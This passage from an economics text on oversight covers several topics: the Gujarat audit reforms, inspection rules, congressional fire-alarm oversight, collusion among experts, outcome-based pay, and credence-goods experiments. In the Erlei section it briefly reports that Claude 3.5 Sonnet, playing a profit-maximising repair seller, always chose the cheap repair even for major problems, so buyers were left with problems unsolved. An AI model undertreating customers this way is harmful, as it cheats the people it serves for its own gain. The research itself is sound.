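The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants that had stayed under the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. Auditors also invented readings just below the limit for some plants that were truly clean, probably because this was cheaper than measuring the very low levels there.

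Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, while the colleges' readings placed only 14 per cent there.

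Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups of plants.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

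The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Truthful reports made little difference to plants that were only slightly over, because the regulator seldom took severe action against small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

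In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction in pollution at 28 per cent and report that the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What the inspectors' judgement was worth

During the same period, the researchers tested a change to the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, reports that 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received extra inspections under a fixed rule and the other 479 did not. The rule guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Inspectors could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

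A fixed rule for choosing which plants to inspect stops inspectors from sparing their friends, but also from using what they know about the plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when the number of inspections doubled. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

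Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the basic inspection game, the principal loses nothing by choosing cases at random because they all look alike to her beforehand, but the regulator in Gujarat had some idea of where to look. Its information was still poor, and the researchers find that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

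### Police patrols and fire alarms

People affected by an agency's decisions may notice problems that an inspector would miss. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways a legislature can watch its agencies. In a "police patrol", the legislature itself examines a sample of an agency's work, for instance through hearings and studies. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, challenge them in court and complain to legislators.

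McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the United States Congress preferred alarms to patrols, and that many scholars had mistaken the scarcity of patrols for neglect of oversight. Patrols take up legislators' time on decisions nobody objects to, and they still miss many harmful ones because they cover only a small share of decisions. With an alarm, the people affected do most of the searching, and a legislator who responds can take credit for helping them.

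Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast extended the argument to administrative law in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision. These steps, known as notice and comment, make it hard for the agency to settle a policy before Congress hears of it. Opponents learn of the proposal early enough to organise, and legislators find out who objects before the regulation takes effect.

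Procedures can also decide who loses when nobody can establish the facts. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast contrast the rules for new drugs and new industrial chemicals. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, whereas the EPA had to prove that a chemical was hazardous before restricting it. A legislator needs no training in toxicology to choose between these burdens of proof. The choice determines whether uncertainty leads to too many restrictions or too few, although it does not reveal whether a particular product is safe.

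### Whose complaints to believe

A water company would like a looser limit whatever the evidence shows, so legislators may learn nothing from its complaint. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when legislators can learn from such complaints. A complaint is more credible if the complainant shares the legislators' interests or stands to lose something by misleading them.

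For example, suppose a company saves 100 if its complaint gets a limit loosened. When the company complains, a review panel loosens 70 per cent of the limits that are too strict and 30 per cent of those that are right. A justified complaint is then worth 70 to the company on average, and an unjustified one is worth 30. If complaining is free, the company objects to every limit. If a complaint costs it between 30 and 70 in fees, lawyers and studies, it objects only when the limit is too strict.

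The cost that makes the company's complaints credible can also deter other affected parties from complaining. Suppose the agency instead sets a limit that is too loose and harms a million households by 1 each. Their total loss is ten thousand times what the company had at stake, but no household will spend 30 to recover 1. Alarms therefore work better when an agency is too strict with a few large companies than when it is too lenient with them. The legislature can reduce this imbalance by paying part of the legal costs of public interest groups or letting one group sue on behalf of many people.

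*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) provides some evidence of such an imbalance in notice and comment. They studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American regulations and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final regulations. This does not prove that agencies favoured business unfairly, because businesses may have submitted better evidence. But they may have done so because they could afford to produce it.

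Complainants also have to notice the harm. In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, larger public meetings reduced missing wages, which workers could check for themselves, but not missing materials. A household may never notice a pollutant whose harm takes decades to appear.

### Experts with opposing interests

Companies that dispute a limit often bring their own toxicologists, so the legislature hears from two experts with different biases. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed this situation in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, both experts know the true state of the world and speak in turn. The principal then does whatever seems best to her, with no payments or promises.

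Krishna and Morgan's "A Model of Expertise" shows that consulting a second expert never helps if both experts are biased in the same direction, because the second has no reason to correct an exaggeration that he also likes. If their biases are opposed, consulting both is always better than consulting one, because the second expert will correct an exaggeration that hurts him. If the first expert can then reply, the principal may even learn the whole truth.

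A legislature that can make promises could use sealed reports instead. Suppose the agency wants s + 0.2, the industry wants s − 0.2, and the true state is 0.5. The legislature promises to adopt any figure on which both agree. If the agency's figure is higher than the industry's, it will set the limit 0.4 above the industry's figure, or at the agency's figure if that is higher still. (When this would exceed 1, it uses a similar penalty in the other direction.)

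If the industry reports 0.5 and the agency claims 0.7, the limit becomes 0.9. The agency wants 0.7, and 0.9 is as far from that as 0.5 is, so the agency gains nothing by exaggerating. If the agency reports 0.5 and the industry claims 0.3, the limit becomes 0.7, which is much worse for the industry than 0.5. Neither side therefore gains by lying if it expects the other to tell the truth.

This scheme depends heavily on both experts knowing exactly the same thing. If their honest measurements differ by 0.01, the legislature may have to set a limit that is wrong by about 0.4, and it would have to keep its promise to do so even when it knows the limit is wrong.

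When a decision covers more than one issue, the legislature can use a gentler method, which Marco Battaglini described in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002). Suppose it has to choose a limit and a deadline for meeting it. The agency wants a stricter limit than the legislature does but agrees with it about the deadline. The industry wants a later deadline but agrees with the legislature about the limit. If the legislature asks the agency only about the deadline and the industry only about the limit, neither can gain by lying while the other tells the truth, however large its bias on the other issue.

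Battaglini showed that the same idea works when each expert disagrees with the principal about both issues. The principal and each expert still agree on one trade-off between the issues, so she asks each expert about that trade-off. This fails if the experts' biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones, for instance if both disagree with her only about strictness. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi later showed that full disclosure can also fail when the range of possible states is limited, because two reports may together imply a state that cannot occur.

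### Collusion

All these methods assume that the experts do not coordinate their answers. Suppose the legislature asks two agencies, each with a bias of 0.2, for sealed reports and promises to adopt the lower figure. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. But both would prefer a figure 0.2 above the truth, and they can easily agree in advance to report it.

Experts with opposed biases find it harder to collude. If one wants a limit above s and the other wants a limit below it, there is no limit that both prefer to s, so one would have to pay the other to accept a change. If they can exchange money and value their losses equally, they will agree on the limit that minimises their combined loss and act like a single agent whose bias is the average of the two. For biases of 0.2 and −0.2, the average is zero, so even a secret deal leaves the limit at s. If the industry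 will pay three times as much as the agency to avoid a given loss, its bias counts three times as much. The weighted average is then −0.1, and the limit is too lax by 0.1.

When there are two issues, experts can collude without paying each other. In the example with the limit and the deadline, suppose the agency is biased by 0.2 towards a stricter limit and the industry by 0.3 towards a later deadline, with squared losses on both issues. If the industry overstates the right limit by 0.1 and the agency overstates the right deadline by 0.1, the agency's loss falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and the industry's from 0.09 to 0.05. The legislature loses 0.02, although neither expert could have gained by lying alone.

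Whitmeyer and Zhang mention a 2007 model by Denis Gromb and David Martimort in which two experts may collude with each other or with the principal. For example, the principal might get one expert to contradict the other so that she can withhold a bonus. Experts who fear this will be less willing to gather information in advance.

A principal can make collusion harder by choosing experts at random and keeping their identities secret until they have reported. Rotation alone may not be enough. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but plants chose their auditors, so a firm known for lenient reports could find another client when its three years were up.

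## Rewarding results instead of compliance

Auditors, rivals and complainants help a principal check what the agent has reported. If she will eventually see the outcome, she can skip the check and pay for the result. A client who knows no law can promise her lawyer a bonus if she wins her case, without having to judge his arguments or find out how many hours he worked.

### The smallest bonus that works

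Suppose careful preparation takes time and effort that the lawyer values at 3, and raises the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. The client pays him a bonus w if she wins and nothing if she loses. He expects 0.9w − 3 if he prepares carefully and 0.6w if he does not. He therefore prepares carefully only if 0.3w is at least 3, which requires a bonus of at least 10.

In general, let c be the cost of effort, p₀ the chance of success without it and p₁ the chance with it. The smallest bonus that induces effort is

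w = c/(p₁ − p₀).

The bonus for matching a second source has the same form, with agreement in place of success. The table shows how the bonus changes as effort makes less difference to the result, with the cost of effort fixed at 3.

| Chance of success without effort | Chance with effort | Smallest bonus | Average payment | Agent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
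| 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 51 |

The surplus is the average payment minus the cost of effort. It equals p₀w, the amount a careless lawyer would collect by luck, because a careful one must be left with at least as much. The client could recover the surplus by charging the lawyer 6 for the right to take the case, but limited liability often rules this out.

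In the last row, the client pays 54 on average for work that costs 3, so she may decide to do without it. If effort raises the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, the bonus is worth paying only if winning is worth at least 30 to her, although the effort would benefit the two of them together if winning is worth more than 10. If effort raises the chance from 0.85 to 0.9, winning must be worth at least 1,080 to her to justify the bonus, but only more than 60 for the effort to benefit them together. Paying for results can therefore leave a lot of worthwhile work undone.

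The client can sometimes save money by rewarding a rarer result. Suppose careful preparation raises the chance of full damages from 0.05 to 0.35 and leaves the chance of a partial award at 0.55. The overall chance of winning still rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A bonus of 10 for full damages alone is enough to make the lawyer careful, and the client pays it in only 35 per cent of cases. Her average payment falls from 9 to 3.5. In general, the average payment is c/(1 − p₀/p₁), so the best result to reward is one that seldom happens without effort. But a lawyer with such a bonus may advise his client to reject a sensible settlement and gamble on full damages.

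The client can see who won without legal knowledge, but she needs some to set the bonus. Suppose careful preparation raises the chance of winning only to 0.8. The lawyer would then need a bonus of 15 to prepare carefully. If she offers 10, he does no extra work and still collects the bonus in 60 per cent of cases.

### Charging for harm

Payment for results can correct a bias as well as a lack of effort. Suppose that, in the pollutant case, the legislature could measure its own loss, (a − s)², soon after the agency set the limit, and could charge the agency's budget k times that amount. An agency with a bias of 0.2 would then minimise

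(a − s − 0.2)² + k(a − s)².

This is lowest at a = s + 0.2/(1 + k). With k = 1, the agency sets every limit 0.1 too strict instead of 0.2, and the legislature's expected loss is 0.01, about a third of the loss under the best cap. With k = 3, the error is 0.05 and the loss is 0.0025.

A charge for harm shrinks the agency's bias, whatever its size or direction. Unlike the budget charge on strictness, it does not have to match the exact bias, so the legislature can use it without knowing the state or which way the agency leans.

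### Late, noisy and partial results

Rewarding results is difficult because the legislature cannot measure its loss soon after the agency acts. Suppose the results of an agent's work take ten years to appear, and he values a payment in ten years at half its amount today. To motivate him as much as a bonus of 10 paid today, the principal must promise him 20 in ten years. If she discounts the future as heavily as he does, the delay costs her nothing extra. But governments can usually borrow more cheaply than their officials can, so the delay usually does cost them more, and an official who expects to have retired by then may ignore the bonus.

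Errors in recording results raise the bonus needed to motivate effort, because they weaken the link between effort and payment. Suppose the principal's record of success or failure is wrong in a fifth of cases. Effort that raises the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 then raises the recorded chance only from 0.56 to 0.74. The bonus rises from 10 to 16.7, and the average payment from 9 to 12.3. An agent who dislikes risk will want even more, because his income now depends partly on recording errors.

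Paying for results may push the agent in the wrong direction if the principal can measure only part of the result. If a legislature charged its water agency for illness but not for the expense of cleaner water, an agency that was already strict would become stricter. Similarly, a teacher paid a bonus for test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

An agent may also improve his results by choosing easier cases. A lawyer who earns a bonus for each win can turn away clients with weak cases, and a surgeon whose pay depends on his patients' survival can avoid the sickest ones. The principal could correct for this by paying more for success in hard cases, but judging which cases are hard takes the expertise she lacks.

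### Limits on actions or targets for results

A principal who sees both the action and the result can attach a penalty to either. For example, an environmental regulator can require factories to install particular equipment or cap their emissions. A legislature can require its central bank to follow a Taylor rule, a formula that calculates the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy, or give it an inflation target. Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, work out when each kind of rule is better.

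The agent has an imperfect forecast of the state. The result is the action he takes minus the state. The principal wants the result to be zero, while the agent wants it to be higher. She sees the action and the result but not his forecast, so she cannot tell whether a bad result came from bias or bad luck. She cannot pay him, and any penalty hurts her too, as when a government dismisses a competent central banker. If penalties hurt only the agent, either kind of rule would correct his bias without any loss to her.

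The basic version has two equally likely forecasts, one high and one low, and the agent's bias is at least as large as the gap between them. The best rule on actions then caps the action at the level that would be right on average. The agent always chooses the cap, so the principal never has to penalise him, but his forecast goes unused.

Under the best rule based on results, the principal penalises the agent whenever the result exceeds a threshold. He then takes a higher action when he forecasts a higher state, so she benefits from what he knows. But he cannot fully control the result, so bad luck sometimes pushes it over the threshold, and she has to penalise him even though he did exactly what she expected.

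For example, let the state have a variance of 1 and the agent a bias of 2. Both sides have squared losses, and a penalty costs each of them 20. Their formulas then give the following results:

| Share of the state's variance the agent cannot foresee | Principal's loss with a cap on the action | Principal's loss with a target for the result | Chance of a penalty under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
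| 4% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 16% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 4.0% |

Halac and Yared prove that the target is better if and only if the agent's information is precise enough. In this example, he must be able to foresee at least about 79 per cent of the variance. Even when he foresees 96 per cent, penalties account for 0.30 of the 0.35 that the principal loses. She will be tempted to waive each penalty, so she needs a strong commitment to the rule.

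A larger bias favours the cap, because the principal would have to penalise the agent more often to restrain him with a target. A heavier penalty favours the target, because a small chance of it is enough to deter him. Halac and Yared also consider a continuous range of forecasts, where the best cap leaves the agent some freedom in low states. The ranking of cap and target still depends in the same way on how precise his information is.

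In the pollutant case, this comparison favours a limit on the action. An agency may understand the pollutant well and still be unable to predict how many people will fall ill, because diet, smoking and other pollutants also affect the total. This unpredictability weakens a target just as much as the agency's ignorance would.

The principal can do better than either rule by combining them. Under the best mixed rule, she announces two caps on the action. She never penalises an action below the lower cap, whatever the result, and always penalises one above the higher cap. She allows an action between the caps if the result meets the target. A regulator might exempt factories with approved equipment from penalties and let others use a different design as long as their measured emissions stay low.

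Halac and Yared note that some policymakers and economists advocated a similar approach for the United States after the global financial crisis. The Federal Reserve had departed far from the Taylor rule, but inflation had stayed near its target.

### Services the buyer cannot judge

In many everyday purchases, such as the motorist's gearbox repair, the buyer soon sees whether the expert solved the problem but cannot tell which service she needed. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973.

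An expert can cheat her in three ways:

- **Undertreatment.** He supplies a service that is too small to solve the problem, for instance by replacing the cheap part when the gearbox is broken.
- **Overtreatment.** He supplies more than the problem requires, for instance by replacing a sound gearbox.
- **Overcharging.** He replaces the cheap part and bills her for a gearbox.

According to *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), theorists have generally assumed either liability or verifiability to keep their model markets from breaking down. Liability requires the expert to solve the buyer's problem, so he cannot undertreat her. Verifiability means that the buyer can prove which service he supplied, which prevents overcharging but does not show whether she needed that service.

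Liability makes the expert responsible for the result, while verifiability lets the buyer confirm what the expert did. Comparing the two therefore tests whether a principal without expertise does better by insisting on results or by checking the agent's actions.

### How equal mark-ups remove the reason to cheat

Proof of the action is useful to the buyer only if the prices give the expert no reason to prefer one service over another. The experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a market in which half of the buyers have a minor problem and half have a major one, but buyers do not know which they have. A minor repair costs the seller 2 and solves only minor problems. A major repair costs the seller 6 and solves either kind. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer. If the buyer and seller do not trade, each gets 1.6.

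The seller posts a price for each repair before he examines the problem. If the buyer can prove which repair the seller carried out, the seller's profit depends only on the mark-up, which is the price minus the cost.

| Price of minor repair | Price of major repair | Mark-up on minor | Mark-up on major | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | always the minor repair |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | always the major repair |
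| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 | no difference |

At prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 whichever repair he sells, so he has no reason to lie about the problem. If he then chooses the right repair, the buyer pays 8 on average for a solution worth 10. She gains 2, which is more than the 1.6 she would get by staying away. She can see that the mark-ups are equal without knowing anything about engines, as long as she knows roughly what each repair costs the seller.

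Liability also works in theory. The seller has to solve the problem, but without verifiability he can charge the major price for any repair. He therefore gives each buyer the cheapest repair that works and bills everyone for the major one. Buyers expect this and accept any major price up to 8. A seller who charges 8 earns 4 on average, as he would with equal mark-ups, and never carries out an unnecessary repair.

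With neither remedy, the seller always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. This solves the problem half the time, so a buyer would pay at most 3.4. Sellers in the experiment could set only whole-number prices, and at a price of 3 a seller would earn just 1, less than by not trading. The theory therefore predicts that the market will collapse with neither remedy and achieve the largest possible gains with either one.

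### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions with 936 students. They created 16 conditions, one for every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition being present or absent. Each student played 16 rounds in one condition, in a group of four buyers and four sellers. In the basic markets, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random each round, and buyers could not identify sellers they had met before.

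| Basic market | Neither remedy | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Overtreatment of minor problems | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | impossible | 75% | impossible |

Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. Liability raised it from less than 20 to more than 80 per cent. Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency, either alone or combined with liability.

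Without liability, the average buyer earned about 1.0 per round and would have earned more by staying out of the market. Buyers learned this slowly. They traded 57 per cent of the time in the round after a seller had solved their problem, but only 32 per cent of the time in the round after undertreatment.

Overcharging was common under liability but did little damage. A seller who bills for a major repair after doing a minor one takes money from the buyer but wastes none, and most sellers had set their two prices close together, so the overcharge was usually small. Buyers did pay more for the protection, however, at an average price of 7.8 under liability alone compared with 7.1 with neither remedy.

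These results show what liability can do when it is perfectly enforced. The software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, so the students did not have to sue anyone or prove a failure in court.

### Why proof of the service failed

Verifiability should have worked by leading sellers to choose equal mark-ups, but only about 4 per cent of the price pairs under verifiability had them. About 95 per cent made the minor repair more profitable. The most common pair was 6 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one. These prices look fair because the seller and the buyer would each gain 3 on average if the seller always did the right repair. But the seller earns 4 from a minor repair and only 2 from a major one. About two-fifths of sellers under verifiability never carried out a major repair in any of the 16 rounds.

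Equal mark-ups did not reliably produce honesty either. Sellers who had set them did a major repair in 40 per cent of the cases where a minor one would have been enough. The most common prices with equal mark-ups were 4 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, which earn the seller 2 either way. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor repair and 2 from the major one. A seller who resents earning less than his customer can therefore equalise their gains by doing the major repair, at no loss to himself.

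Dulleck and colleagues argue that this makes verifiability fragile. When a seller earns the same profit either way, even slight envy or dislike of the buyer can decide what he does. The standard prediction for equal mark-ups is complete honesty, so such motives can only make the outcome worse. With neither remedy, the standard prediction is that sellers always cheat, so sellers with some concern for buyers can only improve the outcome. This may explain why the two markets performed about equally badly. Under liability, an envious or hostile seller cannot undertreat, and unnecessary major repairs would reduce his profit.

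*How social preferences shape incentives in (experimental) markets for credence goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, examined sellers' motives and found that only a minority behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings. In an earlier survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested asking mechanics to put replaced parts in the boot of the car as proof of their work. They withdrew that advice after the experiment.

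### Reputation and competition

In the conditions with reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they learned nothing about how those sellers had treated others. In the conditions with competition, each buyer saw four sellers' prices and chose among them. Efficiency in the 16 conditions was as follows:

| | Basic market | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
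|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both remedies | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Only the two increases from competition under verifiability were statistically significant compared with the basic market. Even with the larger increase, efficiency was about half the level reached under liability.

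With neither remedy, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Competition cut prices by about 2 and brought many more buyers into the market, but when sellers were not liable, many of these buyers paid less for a repair that did not work. Under liability, prices fell so far that the average seller earned less than if he had not traded.

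### Later experiments and evidence from real markets

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a single-round version online with about 300 sellers and 300 buyers in the United States. The repairs had the same costs as in 2011, and each buyer could choose among four sellers. About 65 per cent of buyers approached a seller when there was no remedy. Verifiability did not change this share, but liability raised it to about 80 per cent. Markets produced 84 per cent of the largest possible income under liability, 65 per cent under verifiability and 61 per cent with no remedy. Erlei counts the income of people who did not trade, so these levels are not comparable with the 2011 figures, but the ranking of the remedies is the same.

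Verifiability seems to have failed for a different reason this time. Erlei's sellers generally set prices that gave them no reason to cheat, and only 15 to 20 per cent overcharged. Many buyers still stayed away, perhaps because they did not work out what the prices implied or did not trust sellers who had nothing to gain from honesty.

Erlei also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, act as a seller with instructions to maximise its own earnings. After receiving data from the human markets, it set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability, which gave it the same profit from either repair. Equal mark-ups remove the reason to cheat without giving the seller a reason to be honest, and the model still chose the minor repair every time, even for major problems.

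*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) studied liability without verifiability when the expert sets his price after the diagnosis. Experts who saw a mild problem described it as severe about 60 per cent of the time, so liability did not make them truthful. Buyers accepted about 80 per cent of the high-price offers and still gained from the trade on average. They were less likely to accept as the price rose, which put some limit on what a dishonest expert could charge.

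The experts in that experiment could also mistake a mild problem for a severe one. If a third of problems are severe and an honest expert misjudges a fifth of the mild ones, then 29 per cent of the problems he diagnoses as severe are actually mild. A buyer who later learned that she had paid for an unnecessary treatment could not tell whether the expert had lied or made a mistake.

Evidence from real markets confirms that experts respond to what they earn from each service. Dulleck and colleagues cite American research showing that Caesareans are more frequent when the gap between their fee and the fee for a normal birth is larger. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to undergo one of seven major operations. These studies document the problem, but unlike the laboratory experiment, they do not vary liability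 and verifiability separately.

In medicine, overtreatment seems to be the main problem, although it was rare in the 2011 experiment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest three reasons. Doctors often cannot set their own fees, and they may earn more from the larger treatment under the official fees. A doctor who is unsure of his diagnosis has reason to overtreat if a patient could sue him for doing too little. And insured patients have little reason to object to unnecessary treatment because somebody else pays for it.

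Reputation may work better outside the laboratory, where buyers can learn from one another. Erlei reports that in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, a natural field experiment, online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but giving customers the means to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

### How far liability can reach

Liability is harder to enforce in a real market than in the experiment. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient may know she is still in pain but be unable to prove it in court. The result may also depend on what the buyer does, such as whether a patient follows her doctor's instructions.

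The bonus formula shows how much harder enforcement becomes when results are uncertain. In the experiment, the right repair for a major problem costs the seller 4 more and raises the chance of solving it from 0 to 1, so a penalty of 4 for failure is enough to make him do it. A money-back guarantee would also work at a price of 8, because he would lose more from the refund than he saved on the repair.

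Suppose instead that a patient with a serious condition recovers with probability 0.6 after the minor treatment and 0.9 after the major one. To make the doctor choose the major treatment, the penalty for failure has to be at least 4/0.3, or about 13.3, which is more than the 10 that a cure is worth to the patient. Even if he had to refund the whole price of 8, he would still choose the minor treatment. A doctor who gives the right treatment would also have to pay the larger penalty in a tenth of these cases, so he would charge more or avoid patients with serious conditions.

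## Getting the agent to acquire the knowledge

A doctor who has to pay for failed treatments has a reason to examine his patients carefully. A legislature cannot motivate its agency this way if it will not see the effects of a pollutant limit for decades. This does not matter when the agency already has the knowledge it needs. But an agency facing a new pollutant may know little more than the legislature until its scientists have studied the pollutant, and the legislature cannot see how well they study it.

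### Why an order to investigate is not enough

Suppose the agency's bias is 0.2 and learning the state adds 0.09 to its losses. The legislature orders the agency to investigate before setting a limit.

An agency that has done no research expects the state to be 0.5 on average, so it prefers a limit of 0.7. An agency that has studied the pollutant and found that s = 0.5 also prefers 0.7. Either agency can publish that limit and say it considered all the evidence. The legislature cannot tell them apart, so an order to investigate is as hard to enforce as an order to choose s.

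The legislature could demand visible signs of research, such as a long record, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson found that such demands produce too much visible work and too little hidden work. Stephenson (2008), in *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law*, considers a court that lets the agency act only if it has put effort into research, whatever the research finds. This works only if the court can recognise the effort. The court can also encourage research by forbidding the agency to act without supporting evidence, or by letting it act even when the evidence is unfavourable. Either policy may lead to worse decisions once the research is done.

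Without an enforceable order, the agency investigates only if learning the state s is worth at least 0.09 to it. If it sets the limit at 0.7 without knowing s, its expected loss is the average squared distance between s and 0.5, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833. If it learns s, it can choose its preferred limit and lose nothing. Learning s is therefore worth only 0.0833 to the agency, so it does not investigate.

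The legislature then loses 0.0833 from the agency's ignorance and 0.04 from its bias, a total of 0.123. It would have lost only 0.083 by fixing the limit at 0.5 itself. The research would have been worthwhile for the two of them together, because each would have gained 0.0833 from it, but the agency ignores the legislature's gain when deciding whether to do it.

A cap makes the problem worse. The best cap on an informed agency is 0.8, which still allows an ignorant agency its preferred 0.7 but raises an informed agency's average loss by 0.0213. Learning is then worth only 0.062 to the agency. If the effort of research were equivalent to a loss of 0.07, an unrestricted agency would do it but a capped one would not, so the cap would raise the legislature's loss from 0.04 to 0.123. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson 2011) describes this general trade-off between using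 information well and encouraging officials to gather it.

### Removing the safe middle option

Szalay (2005) shows in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* that a principal can encourage an agent to learn by forbidding the compromise an ignorant agent would choose. He assumes that the agent has no bias, so the two disagree only about how much effort the agent should put into learning.

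In his simplest example, a decision can be low, middle or high. The middle is right with probability 1/4, and each extreme is right with probability 3/8. Each side loses 4 if the decision is one step from the right one and 16 if it is two steps away. An uninformed agent chooses the middle and loses 3 on average, so learning which decision is right is worth 3 to him.

If the principal forbids the middle option, an ignorant agent has to guess at an extreme and loses 7 on average. An informed agent loses 1, because he needs the middle option in only a quarter of cases, so learning is now worth 6 to him. If learning costs 3.5, the ban makes him learn and reduces the principal's loss from 3 to 1. The agent is worse off by 1.5, but the principal can compensate him and still gain. If learning costs more than 4, the ban leaves the two of them worse off in total.

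The same method works in the pollutant case, despite the agency's bias. Suppose the legislature forbids limits between 0.6 and 0.8. An ignorant agency has to move 0.1 away from its preferred 0.7, which raises its expected loss to 0.0833 + 0.1² = 0.0933.

The ban affects an informed agency only in states between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the total. In those states, it shifts the agency's decision by 0 to 0.1, and the average squared distance is 0.1²/3, or 0.0033. The agency's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.00067. Learning is worth 0.09333 − 0.00067 = 0.0927, slightly more than it costs, so the agency investigates.

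The legislature loses 0.04 from the bias and another 0.00067 from the gap, which would only do harm if the agency already knew the state. The total is 0.041, a third of the loss when the agency does not learn. The legislature can reduce this further by widening the gap and adding a cap:

| Permitted limits | Value of learning to the agency | Does it learn at a cost of 0.09? | Legislature's loss |
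|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0833 | no | 0.123 |
| Up to 0.8 | 0.0620 | no | 0.123 |
| Any except those between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.0927 | yes | 0.041 |
| Up to 0.87, except those between 0.55 and 0.85 | 0.0916 | yes | 0.032 |

Szalay suggests that some institutions encourage learning in this way, whether or not anyone designed them to. A judge has to convict or acquit even if the evidence is inconclusive, and a competition authority may have to decide whether a merger would harm consumers. Recruiting committees in political science departments have to either reject a candidate or invite him to visit, so they have more reason to read his file closely than committees in economics, which can also choose to interview him.

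Forbidding middle decisions is not always worthwhile, because an agent who cares very little about the decision will hardly respond, and one who cares a great deal will learn anyway. The best range to forbid may also be small. In one of Szalay's examples with equally likely states, it is about 4.5 per cent of the scale, rising to about 17 per cent when almost all the probability lies at the two extremes. If the agent also responds to money, the principal does better to reduce the agent's pay for middle decisions than to forbid them.

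The principal also has to keep her promise. If the agency finds that s = 0.55, it has to choose a limit of 0.8 even though both sides would prefer 0.75, so the legislature will be tempted to allow 0.75. An agency that expects this leniency has less reason to investigate. Szalay therefore restricts his argument to settings where the principal cannot easily reopen the rule, such as criminal trials, because nobody can change the law for each case.

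### Three forms of the best permitted set

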